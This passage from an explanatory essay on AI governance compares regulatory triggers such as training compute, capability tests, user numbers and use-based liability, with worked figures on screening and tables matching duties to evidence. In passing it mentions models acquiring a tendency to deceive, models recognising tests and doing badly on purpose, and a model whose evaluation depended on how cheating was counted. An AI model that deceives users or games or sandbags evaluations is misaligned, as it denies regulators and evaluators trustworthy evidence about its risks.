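Heim and Koessler suggest adding capability tests to identify the most capable models and user numbers to identify the most widely used ones. In his Joint Research Centre study, Vanschoren proposes combining capability results with safety benchmarks, which test for potential harms. This could distinguish between the two models in Hooker's example, only one of which has had safety training.

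The parts of a combined test can also apply at different times. A regulator could use compute or spending to decide which models developers must report before training, capability tests to decide which safeguards those models need before release, and user numbers to decide whether to add duties later.

### Regulating uses and harms instead

Some people reject every trigger based on models or their developers. The same model can plan a school lesson or write a fraudulent email, so in their view the law should punish fraud, set rules for lending and hiring, and make people pay for the harm they cause. Developers would remain free to experiment. Courts and agencies would judge how people had used a model, so regulators wouldn't have to predict its capabilities.

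Much of this is undisputed. Heim and Koessler say most AI rules should not depend on compute, and would address discrimination in hiring or education mainly by regulating how organisations use the model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that even without a threshold, courts could treat a model's training compute as an indication of whether harm was foreseeable. People disagree about whether such law is enough.

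Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulating how models are used isn't enough, because some dangers arise before anyone uses the finished model. Users can't detect or correct a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training, and they may be the ones it deceives. Rules for customers would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which came from one of OpenAI's own tests. Liability is also a weak remedy if an attack kills thousands of people or the company can't afford the damages.

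Use-based law can also be more burdensome than it sounds. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed both documents, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A narrower bill could avoid this problem. The stronger reason not to rely on use-based law alone is that some harms are too large to repair afterwards.

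### The triggers compared

| Trigger | When it is known | Who can check it | What it misses | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Regulators with company or cloud records | Efficient and distilled models | Anyone who trains a large model |
| Capability | Once there is a model to test | Evaluators with good access | Abilities the tests fail to bring out | Developers and evaluators |
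| Estimated risk | After capability tests | Nobody reliably, so far | Unforeseen ways of causing harm | Developers and regulators |
| Research spending | When the company sets its budget | Auditors and regulators | Small, efficient developers | A few rich companies |
| Number of users | After release | Hosts, and regulators through their reports | Dangerous models with few users | Hosts of popular models |
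| Inference compute | During use | Cloud companies and other hosts | Models on private hardware | Hosts and heavy users |
| Uses and harms | During use or after harm | Courts and specialised agencies | Dangers that arise in development | Mostly businesses that use AI |

Training compute and research spending are the only triggers available before training starts. Both miss many of the same models, so there is a good case for using one of them first and a different kind of trigger later.

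### What a mistake costs

Suppose 14 of the models trained in a given year are dangerous. A low compute threshold covers 60 models, 12 of them dangerous, and a high threshold covers 20, 10 of them dangerous. The regulator can examine 20 models a year, and we optimistically assume that it always detects the danger when it examines a dangerous model.

Under the high threshold, it examines every model and finds 10 dangerous ones. Under the low threshold, it can examine only a third of them. If it picks at random, it finds

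20 × 12/60 = 4

on average. The low threshold covers more of the dangerous models, but the regulator finds fewer.

A short automatic screening test can reverse this. Suppose the regulator first runs one on all 60 models, and it flags 11 of the 12 dangerous models and 9 of the 48 harmless ones. The regulator then examines the 20 flagged models and finds the 11 dangerous ones. If a worse test flags 9 dangerous models and 18 harmless ones, the regulator can examine only 20 of those 27 and finds between 6 and 7 dangerous models on average.

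| Threshold | How the regulator chooses 20 models | Dangerous models found |
|---|---|---|
| Low | At random | 4 on average |
| Low | After the worse screening test | 6.7 on average |
| High | Examines all 20 | 10 |
| Low | Most training compute first | 10 |
| Low | After the better screening test | 11 |

The screening test does better than the high threshold only if it flags at least 11 of the 12 dangerous models and more than half of the models it flags are dangerous. That standard is hard for a quick test to meet, especially if models can recognise the test and do badly on purpose.

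Under the low threshold, however, the regulator can simply examine the 20 models with the most compute first. These are the same 20 that exceed the high threshold, so it would find the same 10. A low threshold need not make the regulator less effective, and the regulator also learns that the other 40 models exist. The added burden falls on the developers of those 40. Two dangerous models are below both thresholds, so the regulator would have to learn about them in other ways, such as from incidents or whistleblowers.

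With the same numbers, lowering the threshold adds 40 models, of which 2 are dangerous and 38 harmless. Extending a duty to all of them is worthwhile if the benefit of imposing it on one dangerous model outweighs the burden of imposing it on 19 harmless ones.

### Matching duties to evidence

Whether a threshold can acceptably catch 19 models unnecessarily for every dangerous one depends on the duty it triggers. A notification consists mostly of information the developer already has, so 19 unnecessary notifications are a small burden for learning about one dangerous model, while 19 unnecessary bans would be a very large one.

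| Duty | Cost if the model is harmless | What delay could cost | Good enough trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification and documentation | Low | The regulator doesn't know which models to examine | Compute or research spending |
| Incident reports | Very low unless something goes wrong | Others can't protect themselves in time | Compute or research spending |
| Security | Considerable, but the developer can reduce it later | Thieves take parameters that nobody can recover | Compute or research spending, until tests justify a change |
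| Capability tests | Often weeks of work | The developer releases a dangerous model unknowingly | Compute or research spending |
| Limits on release | High for the developer and its customers | Serious harm, possibly irreversible | Evidence about the model itself |

Security is the most expensive duty that a crude trigger can justify. It has to be in place before anyone knows what the model can do, because it can't help once the model has been stolen. Heim and Koessler would let a developer relax its precautions later if the model turns out to be safe enough, but the developer should first have to make a serious attempt to elicit dangerous capabilities.

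Limits on release need better evidence than a compute threshold. In the example, a ban based on the low threshold would be wrong for 48 of 60 models, and one based on the high threshold would be wrong for 10 of 20. A regulator needs evidence about the particular model, such as a test in which it completed a realistic attack, or a serious incident it caused.

The AI Act requires developers of models in its strictest class to reduce risks as well as report them, and compute alone seems too weak a basis for that requirement. Heim and Koessler argue that the code of practice can address this by making the required safeguards depend on test results. As an exception, they say a government could impose stricter duties based on compute alone if the threshold were so high that it affected only a few rich companies, as with a requirement for the largest cloud companies to verify their customers' identities.

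The hardest cases are models with ambiguous results, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon depended on how METR treated cheating. A developer can release such a model if the regulator has to prove that it is dangerous, but may never be able to release a strong model if developers have to prove safety. A short, fixed delay for testing would be a reasonable compromise. It would restrict developers much less than a ban, so a crude trigger could justify it, and it would be most valuable before a developer releases open weights.
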